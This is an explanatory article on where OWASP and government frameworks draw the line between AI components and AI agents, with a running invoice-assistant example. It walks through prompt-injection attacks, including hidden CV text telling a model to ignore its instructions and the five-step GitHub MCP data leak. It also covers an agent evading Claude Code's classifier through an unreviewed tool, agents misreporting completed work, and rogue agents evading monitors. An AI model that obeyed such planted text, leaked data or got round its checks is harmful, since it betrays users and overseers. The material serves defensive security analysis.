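# Where risk frameworks should draw the line between AI components and AI agents

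## What is the difference between an AI component and an AI agent?

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Companies build such models into their software in two broad ways. A model used as a component does one job inside an application, such as summarising a document, and the application's other code determines what happens with the result. An agent is a system in which the model chooses its own next steps towards a goal and acts on other systems, for instance by searching a database or sending an email.

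Security bodies and regulators have begun to ask for different precautions for AI components and AI agents. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, added the boundary to its list for LLM applications and referred builders of agents to a separate list. This boundary is only useful if people can tell which side a system falls on. Whether a system is a component or an agent depends less on the model than on the software around it.

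### Model, application and harness

*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Everything else in a finished product is ordinary software. When the model is a component, the application collects the input, calls the model and uses the answer in a fixed way. An agent also needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, planning and repeated turns. A tool is a function outside the model that runs at the model's request, such as a search, a database query or a payment.

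The terminology is not settled. When one of the glossary's writers asked people at a 2026 machine-learning conference what "harness" meant, their explanations differed. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* offers a usable distinction between the harness, the environment and the platform. The environment is what the agent works on, such as files, browsers and databases. The platform is the commercial channel that provides the agent to customers. The harness sits between them, turning the model's outputs into actions and the results into new inputs.

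The harness also accounts for much of what an agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, reports that a capable harness running mid-tier models can match top-tier models at finding and fixing security weaknesses. So knowing which model a system uses is not enough to judge its risk. The same model can summarise letters in one product and move money in another, and United Nations University concludes that institutions should evaluate the model and its harness together. Systems also differ in how much of the control flow (the order of steps a program takes) they leave to the model, and *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) defines agents by that share.

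### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an assistant whether an invoice from a printing firm looks right, and the assistant has one tool, a search of the company's supplier register. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two companies' instructions for developers, set out the same sequence:

1. The application sends the model the clerk's question, the text of the invoice and a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and the information it needs, here a supplier's name.
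2. The model returns a structured request instead of an answer. The request contains the name of the tool and the supplier to search for.
3. The application's code reads the request and runs the search.
4. The code calls the model again, with everything so far plus the search result.
5. The model writes its answer for the clerk, or it asks for another search and the code returns to step 3.

The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". It receives the description of the tool and the result, and never the code in between. That leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3 in which ordinary software has the last word. The code can check the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person agrees. A developer can also narrow the choice beforehand: OpenAI provides settings that force the model to call one particular function or stop it from calling any. (For some tools the gap moves out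 of the developer's reach. When the model asks for a web search, Anthropic can run it on its own servers, and the application usually learns of the search after it has happened.)

Step 4 matters just as much for security, because it puts outside text, such as a supplier record, a web page or an email, into the same model input as the developer's instructions.

Memory also works through that stream. A model appears to remember earlier parts of a task because the harness sends it that text again at every turn, which Hugging Face calls short-term memory. Persistent memory is information that a system stores in one session and feeds back to the model in a later one. Finally, autonomy is how far the system proceeds without a person approving its steps. Two harnesses with identical tools can differ in autonomy if one pauses for approval at every step and the other never does.

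### Prompt injection, permissions and blast radius

Prompt injection is text that changes a model's behaviour against its developer's intent, often hidden in material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply. David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands strictly separate from data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be completely fixed.

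Developers have nevertheless made prompt injection much harder. In July 2026, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced test results in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The fifteen-attempt figure is more relevant to an accounts department, since a fraudster can easily send fifteen invoices. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks typed straight into the chat and higher ones against attacks arriving through tools and outside content. Willison (2026), commenting on a trial in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, still advised against any production system where a successful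 attempt could do irreversible damage.

The damage a system can do depends on its permissions, meaning what its credentials allow it to read, change or spend. David C suggests estimating this damage by assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking what the worst outcome would be. A system's blast radius is everything a failure or attack could reach through its permissions and connections. OWASP calls it "excessive agency" when a model is given more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, which enlarges the blast radius for no benefit.

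A downstream consequence is broader and includes any effect on other systems or people that follows from a model's output, whoever or whatever acts on that output. If a clerk pays a false invoice because the model's summary left out a warning sign, the lost money is a downstream consequence even though the model had no permissions.

### What separate treatment changes

A risk taxonomy lists ways in which a kind of system can fail or be attacked, usually with defences for each. A team building a system goes through the list and checks whether each entry could apply to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends that organisations do this before deploying an agent. A team that uses the wrong list will fail to check for some risks.

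Separate risk treatment means assessing, permitting, monitoring and assigning responsibility for a system under rules that do not apply to ordinary AI features. The most basic change is in identity. A summarising feature can run under the application's own account, but the Australian Signals Directorate wants each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, an entry in a register of known agents and only the privileges its task requires. It also wants the system to check those privileges at every request. If the system checks them only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over the agent can keep using an old permission.

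People also approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to undo, such as deleting critical records. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the directorate says explicitly that the agent must not make that decision. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents takes a similar approach. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval.

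Agents also need more detailed logs. For a summariser, the input and output make a fairly complete record. For an agent, the operator also needs a record of tool calls, memory use and any changes in privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs. It concedes that such logs grow long and repetitive, and that it is hard to find anything meaningful in them.

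An agent has to be tested differently from a component because its mistakes accumulate. A tester can give a summariser one document and grade one answer, but an agent changes things as it works, so an early error can carry into later steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a twenty-step task runs without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, so the tester has to check the outcome as well as the report. It also notes that results vary between runs, so an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

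Finally, someone has to be accountable for the system. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to write legal accountability and ownership of the risk into their policies. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, each agent under Singapore's framework has a supervising user or department that authorises its actions.

Most of these measures are familiar from older computer security. The directorate wants organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks and opposes making AI security a discipline of its own. "Separate" here means that one kind of system carries extra obligations, which may well fall to the same security team.

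Treating an agent as a component means leaving those obligations out. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the result with a hypothetical procurement agent. For convenience, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

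Treating a component as an agent also causes problems, though less dramatic ones. The team has to maintain credentials, approval steps and long test suites that protect against no real risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that even isolating tools from the rest of a system, which is safe, takes upkeep because every new capability needs configuring. Needless approval prompts also leave people with less attention for the necessary ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

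The exact percentages may not apply to an accounts office, because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session is more likely to apply, since a clerk who has clicked "approve" on fifty harmless summaries can easily miss a harmful request.

### An invoice assistant in six versions

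The invoice example can be extended into six systems that differ in a few specific ways. In each system, a model reads the invoices that a company receives from its suppliers. Because the invoices come from outside the company, a stranger may have written the text the model reads.

| Version | What the model can ask for | What it keeps between sessions | What happens with its output |
|---|---|---|---|
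| A | Nothing | Nothing | A clerk reads a summary of the invoice |
| B | Nothing; fixed code looks up the supplier first and adds the record to the input | Nothing | A clerk reads the summary |
| C | Read-only lookups of its own choice | Nothing | A clerk reads the summary |
| D | The same lookups as C | Its own notes | A clerk reads the summary |
| E | The same lookups, and payments | Its own notes | The harness carries out the payments it requests, and a clerk reads the summary |
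| F | Nothing | Nothing | Other software pays every invoice that the output approves |

B and C may consult the same supplier record. In B the code fetches that record every time, before the model reads anything. In C the model reads the invoice first and can then search the supplier register, purchase orders or past payments in any order, or skip the lookups. Neither version can change those databases.

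D can record in March that a supplier has changed its bank account, and consult that note when the next invoice arrives in April. E can do everything D can and also send money. *Elements of agentic systems*, a reference guide from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists binding transactions such as payments as a separate capability from searching or handling data.

F is built differently from the rest. Its model reads one invoice and writes "approve" or "reject", as it might for a clerk. A separate payment program, which contains no AI, reads that word and transfers the money if it is "approve", without a person looking at the invoice first.

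## Where does OWASP draw the line between its two lists?

Of the six invoice systems, version A is clearly a component and version E is clearly an agent. OWASP's wording does not settle how to classify the four in between. This is partly because OWASP wrote about agents in its LLM list for years before it had a second list for them, and most of that material is still in the LLM list.

### From one entry to a second list

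Two of the ten entries in the 2023 edition of the LLM list already dealt with models that act: excessive agency and insecure plugin design ("plugin" was then a common name for a tool). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, OWASP dropped the plugin entry in the 2025 edition and divided its content between excessive agency and supply chain, which covers risks in third-party components.

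OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. The causes are more functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs. OWASP counts taking a high-impact action without an independent check as too much autonomy.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer picks an extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends an email whose hidden text makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads messages, using a login that only permits reading, or making the user press "send" on every message.

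The same entry describes software that lets the model choose extensions and calls the model repeatedly, using each answer to direct the next call. It also mentions a compromised agent misleading other agents. So the 2025 LLM list already covered agents.

The OWASP members who specialised in agents thought one entry was not enough. In February 2025 they published a taxonomy of threats to agentic AI, followed by guides to threat modelling and secure development. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) explains that the project had discussed excessive agency before but needed to go deeper. The Agentic list, published on 9 December 2025, covers agents that "plan, act, and make decisions across complex workflows" (OWASP, 2025). John Sotiropoulos, a practitioner at DeepCyber.AI, chaired the work.

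For the next eight months OWASP had two lists, and the LLM list contained no rule for dividing systems between them. OWASP added one in the 2026 edition of the LLM list, dated 3 August. Both leads of that edition have ties to companies that sell security products. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, according to OWASP's (2026) announcement. Rock Lambros presented the new edition on the blog of Zenity, which sells controls for AI agents, and disclosed the double role there. In *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026) advises reading Wilson's commentary as the work of both a project lead and a vendor's executive.

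A company that sells agent security has a reason to want agents treated as a separate problem. That incentive doesn't make the boundary wrong, but it does make the entries better evidence of where the boundary is than the leads' articles about them.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' votes. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs, which quotes Wilson on the method, reports that the team built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers found that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

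The vote kept three-quarters of the weight, and the incidents received the rest. The leads reasoned that the list is a consensus of practitioners and that a single noisy year of data should not overturn it. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident record differed widely.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and here the vote and the incidents agreed. Unbounded consumption, which covers uncontrolled use of expensive computing, rose further, from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. This is the entry for applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the fall is relative, since OWASP widened the entry's scope and other risks simply became more urgent. (The reshuffle also changed the numbering: LLM06 meant excessive agency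 in 2025 and means unbounded consumption now, so an entry number is ambiguous without its year.)

The gap between the vote and the incident record was widest for misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that looks credible. Voters ranked it near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh, two places higher than before. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to a change in how companies use models. A wrong answer used to stay in a chat window, where a person might notice it, but now it may trigger a tool call or approve an action, even without an attacker.

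These figures only loosely support a separate list for agents. OWASP takes the rise of excessive agency as a sign that agentic deployments are where the damage happens, but it sorted the incidents by type of risk, not by type of system. The ranking therefore cannot show how many incidents came from components and how many from agents, or whether tools or memory made the difference. NTT Data's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese column comparing the two editions, also notes that OWASP added nothing substantial to the excessive agency entry when the entry moved up the ranking. It concludes that a danger practitioners had long expected has now occurred in practice.

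Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its rank. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that reducing that agency makes it less secure. This is a fair warning against restricting agency by reflex, but it does not really conflict with OWASP's definition. Agency is excessive when it goes beyond what the task needs, and repairing security gaps may need a great deal of it.

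### Why prompt injection stayed first

OWASP kept prompt injection in first place, although it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the leads believe security teams fight it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database, which they call a "defense effect". On this view, the risk would return if spending on defence stopped. Invicti adds that attackers now have more places to hide instructions, including images, audio, connected tools and stored memories.

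The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if the classifiers filed hidden instructions that ended in data leaks under "sensitive information disclosure". Telling these explanations apart would require figures on attempted attacks, which databases of vulnerabilities and harms do not usually contain. The argument also means that no count could be evidence against the entry, because even a low one is taken as a sign that the defences work.

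In practice the vote determined the result, but a weighted average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection first. Suppose it ranked first in the vote and eleventh among the incidents. Its weighted average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it ranked second in both, would average 2 and overtake it. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a wide lead in the vote counted for more than a narrow one.

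The edition ranks first a risk that nobody can fully remove, which also explains its main advice to developers, to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. According to Constantin, Wilson recommends read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and anything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Almost all of this advice is for systems that act, although Wilson leads a list whose stated subject is components.

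### Two readings of the boundary

Invicti and Respan give the 2026 scope statement in nearly the same terms. The LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the Agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor. Both say an actor can call tools, has memory that lasts between sessions, and sets off consequences downstream, but neither specifies whether a system needs all three features or only one.

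The choice matters a lot for the invoice systems. The table below counts a consequence only when software acts on the model's output without a person in between.

| Version | Tools the model can call | Memory between sessions | Consequences without a person in between | If all three are required | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Component | Component |
| B | No | No | No | Component | Component |
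| C | Yes | No | No | Component | Agent |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Component | Agent |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent | Agent |
| F | No | No | Yes | Component | Agent |

If OWASP requires all three features, only E is an agent. If the company deleted E's notes every evening, E would become a component, even though it could still pay a fraudster's invoice the next morning. A coding assistant that can delete files but forgets everything at the end of a session would also be a component. So this reading leaves out many systems that act, including F, which pays invoices all day.

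If any one feature is enough to make a system an agent, then C is an agent because it can look up a supplier, and so is a chatbot that remembers which language a customer prefers. If a consequence includes anything that follows from the output, whoever carries it out, then A is an agent too, since the clerk may pay an invoice based on the summary. Companies generally don't pay for models whose output affects nothing, so this reading would put nearly every business application on the Agentic list.

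Other descriptions of the line do not settle the question. Writing for Zenity, Lambros mentions only tools and memory in one passage, adds downstream consequences in another, and places the line at the point where the model can act. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* gives the third feature as "execution rights". That is narrower than consequences, because the model in F has no right to execute anything, yet money moves when it writes "approve". OWASP's own description of the Agentic list mentions planning and complex workflows but not memory.

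Two vendors have proposed tests that are easier to apply than OWASP's three features. A10 Networks, which sells network security, draws the line at authority, because an agent runs with credentials and permissions that an attacker can inherit. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* contrasts a single model response with a workflow of several steps. The two tests can give different results. A system that calls the model once and then makes one payment with the model's credentials would count as an agent under A10's test, but might not under CyberSaint's.

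The entries are evidence against both strict readings. Excessive agency, now LLM03, is about models that can call tools. If having tools were enough to move a system out of the LLM list, LLM03 would have almost nothing left to cover. Requiring all three features, on the other hand, would make the Agentic list too narrow. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates ASI02, tool misuse, with an attack that doesn't involve persistent memory, one of the three. An agent is asked to clean up old items, and an attacker's input tricks it into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them and sends the data outside the company.

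OWASP's three features therefore work better as a description of a typical agent than as a test. The description is adequate for someone deciding what to read, but a rule that imposes obligations on only one of the two categories needs more precision.

### The entries side by side

In an appendix to the 2026 LLM list, OWASP maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the Agentic list. The table below is a separate comparison that matches entries by subject, using the descriptions by Respan and Sotiropoulos.

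| LLM list (2026) | Nearest entry in the Agentic list | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | LLM01 covers any unintended change in the model's behaviour; ASI01 covers a change in the goal an agent pursues |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | No separate entry; leaks appear as results of ASI01 and ASI02 | LLM02 includes leaks through logs, tool requests and the model's written reasoning |
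| LLM03 Excessive agency | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation; ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | LLM03 covers powers the task does not need; ASI02 covers harmful use of legitimate tools; ASI03 covers inherited or leaked credentials |
| LLM04 Supply chain | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | LLM04 centres on models, training data and add-ons to models; ASI04 centres on tools and agents that a system connects to while running |
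| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | LLM05 includes tampering with training; ASI06 covers what a running agent remembers or reads |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | None | Runaway computing costs, interrupted service and copying of the model |
| LLM07 Misinformation | ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | LLM07 covers the false output; ASI09 covers people's trust in an agent |
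| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | None | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users are not meant to see |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | LLM09 covers flaws in the search that selects text for the model; ASI06 covers planted text |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | ASI05 Unexpected code execution | LLM10 covers any unchecked output that reaches other software; ASI05 covers unsafe code that an agent writes or runs |
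| None | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged, altered or repeated messages between agents |
| None; LLM07 is closest | ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault that spreads through linked agents |
| None | ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent that departs from its purpose and goes on acting |

The most similar entries in the two lists are LLM01 and ASI01. Respan lists three things that make prompt injection worse in the 2026 entry: the model receives instructions and outside text in one stream, an injection can persist in memory, and a manipulated output can become a real action. The last two are features of agents by OWASP's own description.

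NTT Data singles out an example that OWASP added to the same entry. An attacker writes instructions into a channel that a company trusts but almost anyone can post to, such as a support ticket. An employee's model reads the ticket and acts with the employee's privileges, perhaps copying out a whole database, which the attacker could not have done directly. OWASP describes this attack on an agent in its list for components.

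Excessive agency and tool misuse are easier to tell apart. Suppose the company gives version E exactly the lookups and payments its task requires. Its agency is then not excessive, but version E can still act on a false invoice and pay the wrong account with a legitimate tool. OWASP's recommendation in LLM03 that humans approve high-impact actions is a partial defence, but the failure fits ASI02 better. Cases like this are a good reason to have more than one entry on agents.

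The lists also overlap in the other direction, with ordinary applications needing the Agentic list. Many question-answering tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The model needs no tools or persistent memory for this, but Sotiropoulos still includes RAG stores in ASI06, alongside agents' memories and the input a model receives in a single call.

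Version B has the same weakness. Its fixed code always fetches the supplier's record, so an attacker who plants false bank details in the supplier register can mislead the model. B is a component on both readings in the table above, but its developers would still benefit from reading ASI06.

Conversely, LLM09 covers part of an agent's memory. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, describes LLM09 as covering the technology behind RAG, AI memory and semantic search. This technology uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software compares them to find passages on similar subjects. The weaknesses include stores that several customers share without proper separation, so that one customer's search can reveal something about another's documents even without a hidden instruction. If version D keeps its notes in such a store, its developers need LLM09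 as well as ASI06.

OWASP's treatment of human trust has moved between the lists. Respan notes that the 2023 LLM list had an entry called "overreliance", which OWASP later renamed "misinformation", shifting the focus from the user to the output. The user's misplaced trust now has its own entry in the Agentic list, ASI09. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory distorts an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment meets company policy, and a finance officer approves the fraudulent payment. A clerk could just as easily trust a bad summary from version A, which is not an agent.

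One of OWASP's diagrams fits the overlaps between the two lists better than its scope statement does. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading published on a Taiwanese developers' site, reports that the 2026 document arranges the ten risks in rings. Entry points for an attack are on the outside, impacts are in the centre, and between them are amplifiers, which turn small problems into large ones. Excessive agency is one of the amplifiers. On this view, the ability to act makes other failures worse, and systems can have more or less of it. Lambros similarly argues on Zenity's blog that most of the LLM list's risks do damage only once the model can act. If so, the component list is largely about models that are becoming agents.

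### What each list leaves out

ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10 are the Agentic list's most distinctive entries. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description. Other agents treat it as legitimate and send it messages, which the attacker can read or change. The 2025 entry on excessive agency mentioned compromised peer agents, but its remedies covered permissions and approval, not how one agent could verify another's messages.

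The example for ASI08 is a group of agents that defend a company's network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, the others accept the alert, and together they cause an outage by shutting down systems and cutting connections. ASI10 covers agents that drift from their purpose or come under hostile control and keep operating, sometimes evading the people who monitor them.

ASI07 and ASI08 depend on how many agents there are and how they are connected, which none of the three features in OWASP's scope statement covers. Version E has tools, memory and consequences, and it is an agent on both readings. But these two entries of the Agentic list barely apply to it, because it works alone and there are no messages between agents to forge.

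There was also less evidence for these two entries when the list came out. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tied six of the ten entries to named incidents or demonstrations, including EchoLeak, Amazon Q, an attack on Gemini's memory and, for ASI10, a failure at Replit. They named none for ASI07 or ASI08, and Sotiropoulos's examples for both are believable but hypothetical.

Some risks that seriously affect agents appear only in the LLM list. Eilon Cohen, who leads research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that a failed step may keep repeating. Limiting the number of chat messages does little to prevent this. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and an automatic cut-off. OWASP covers the risk under unbounded consumption, LLM06, with a cross-reference to the Agentic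 list, which has no entry on cost. A team that decided it had built an agent and read only the Agentic list could miss this risk.

A few problems fit poorly in either list. Version F, for example, is spread across three LLM entries. Improper output handling mainly concerns output that is unsafe for the software receiving it, such as malicious code, but the word "approve" is harmless. Misinformation covers wrong answers that an automated process acts on, but the remedies that Infosecurity Magazine reports are better sources and verification of claims. Excessive agency includes high-impact actions that nobody checks, but OWASP explains agency as the ability to call functions through extensions, and F's model has no extensions. F's developers would have to assemble their own guidance from all three entries.

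Reviewer fatigue is another gap. In its work on both lists, OWASP recommends human approval for dangerous actions. However, reviewers grow less careful over a long session, as Anthropic found when it tested approval prompts. ASI09 is the nearest entry, but Sotiropoulos describes it as an attacker exploiting people's trust, and reviewers can tire without an attacker. Sotiropoulos does include the difficulty of scaling human oversight among the new risks of agentic AI, though it did not become an entry.

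Neither list has an entry on who is accountable for a system's mistakes either, which the Australian Signals Directorate and Singapore both want settled before an agent is deployed. The omission is understandable in security checklists, but it means a company cannot build separate risk treatment for AI components and agents from OWASP's lists alone.

### OWASP's answer: use both lists

Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 document describes the two lists as complementary and states that neither gives the full picture alone. The entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the Agentic list. According to Cyber Security News, teams whose model has tools, persistent memory and execution rights should use both lists. The practical reason, according to Respan, is that many real incidents fall on the line between them.

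This answers much of the criticism, because every system stays on the LLM list and the boundary only determines whether its developers should also read the Agentic list. If they are unsure about version C, they can read both and skip the entries on messages between agents. The main danger is that a team will mistake its product for a component and stop after the LLM list. B's developers could reasonably make that mistake, and they would miss ASI06. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary from the security company Mend.io, suggests avoiding the problem by recording what each system can do instead of which list it belongs to.

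The answer is less helpful to people who use the lists to assess products. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan points out that auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline. A customer's questionnaire may well ask for a yes or no on whether a product contains an agent. A developer who misclassifies version C either reads ten extra entries or leaves ten unread. But if the customer also demands a separate identity, approval steps and detailed logs for every agent, the supplier's answer may determine whether it has weeks of extra work. OWASP's three features do not settle which answer is correct.

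## Do tools make a model an agent?

The ability to call tools is the first of OWASP's three features of an agent, and it covers a wide range of systems. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a summary of a 2025 workshop that the US standards agency held with about 140 experts, counts both calculators and robotic arms as tools. A model with a calculator is hardly more dangerous than a model without one. The risk a tool adds depends on what it can do and who decides to use it.

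### Four kinds of tool access

In the simplest arrangement, fixed code calls the tool and passes the result to the model, as in version B of the invoice assistant. This adds a weakness that version A lacks, because an attacker can plant false details in the supplier register. But the attacker can influence only the summary, because the model cannot trigger any further tool calls.

Version C lets the model choose among read-only tools, so hostile text can also influence what the system reads. An attacker might write on an invoice that someone has already checked the bank details, and the model might then skip the lookup that would have exposed the fraud. The model might also fetch records that the clerk never asked about, such as another supplier's prices. Some of these errors can happen without an attacker. For example, the model may look up the wrong supplier if two have similar names.

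Version E adds a tool that changes another system, so a mistake moves money, whereas a mistake in C produces a bad summary that the clerk can still question. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, makes the same distinction between tools. Attacks arrive through those that read emails, files and web pages, and target those that send, write or delete. The paper counts a defence as successful only if every call with side effects matches what the user's request authorised.

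Finally, some models can write and run code, which lets them make tools that nobody gave them. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking a coding agent why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then leaving the computer for a few minutes. The agent tried to find a browser window through the operating system's scripting tool but didn't have permission, so it wrote a short program that found the window another way and took a screenshot. It also built a small web server to collect measurements from the page, though the eventual fix was two lines long.

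The agent was working on its assigned task, and nothing went wrong. But a list of approved tools is a poor guide to what such a system can do. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' tool calls, describes a related gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's automatic mode allows read-only calls and some edits inside the project, and sends shell commands and external actions to a classifier for review. In a stress test, an agent could sometimes make the same change through a tool that the classifier did not review. If a model can run code, the limits that matter are those of the account and machine it runs on.

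Tools that act on other systems are becoming more popular. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. About half only read data, and 36% act on other systems, but the latter's share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect developers trying tools out, since a downloaded tool may never run.

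### Why read-only tools are not automatically safe

NIST sorts tools by whether they can only read or can also change things, and separately by whether they work in a trusted environment. Searching a company's own documents and searching the open web are both read-only, but the web is untrusted because anyone can publish a page. Untrusted text becomes much more dangerous when the same agent also has a tool that can send data out.

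The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack with five steps:

1. A user connects an agent to GitHub's official MCP tools, which can reach both the user's public and private repositories.
2. An attacker posts an issue, which is a public bug report, on the public repository. Its text contains instructions to collect information about the author from all of the author's repositories.
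3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent reads the attacker's issue, follows the instructions and opens the private repositories.
5. The agent writes what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. The attacker can read it there.

The demonstration leaked the names of private projects, a salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the chat program in the test requires the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

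heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack did not use a bug in GitHub's software. The agent worked through the user's own account, and the user was entitled to make every one of its calls. Reading a bug report, opening a private repository and proposing a change are all routine, and the harm came from doing them in that order. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the leak to a combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

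Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which blocks the damaging sequence and leaves every tool available. The company sells software that enforces such rules. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls on public repositories for credentials and other secrets. Scanning would help if an agent leaked a password, but not if it leaked a salary or a plan to move abroad, because these do not look like credentials.

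Version C has no tool for sending data to outsiders, so a hidden instruction in an invoice cannot deliver the company's records to the person who wrote it. Adding one tool that seems read-only could change that. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* lists fetching a web page among its read tools, but every fetch also sends a request. The model writes the address for that request and could include another supplier's prices in it, where the website's owner would see them. Before calling a tool read-only, a developer needs to check where its requests go.

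### Three definitions based on who decides

Software engineers often define agents by what chooses the next step, regardless of what the tools can do. Ou, writing for LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. Ou separates three decisions: what each step produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available. In version B, the model decides only what its own step produces. In versions C and E, it also picks the next step from a fixed list. A model that runs code can add steps to the list.

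Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, prefers a shorter definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison doesn't require long-term memory, because the loop already carries earlier steps forward. Willison, who once collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, thinks engineers may now largely agree on this one, but finds that business people often still use the word to mean a replacement for an employee.

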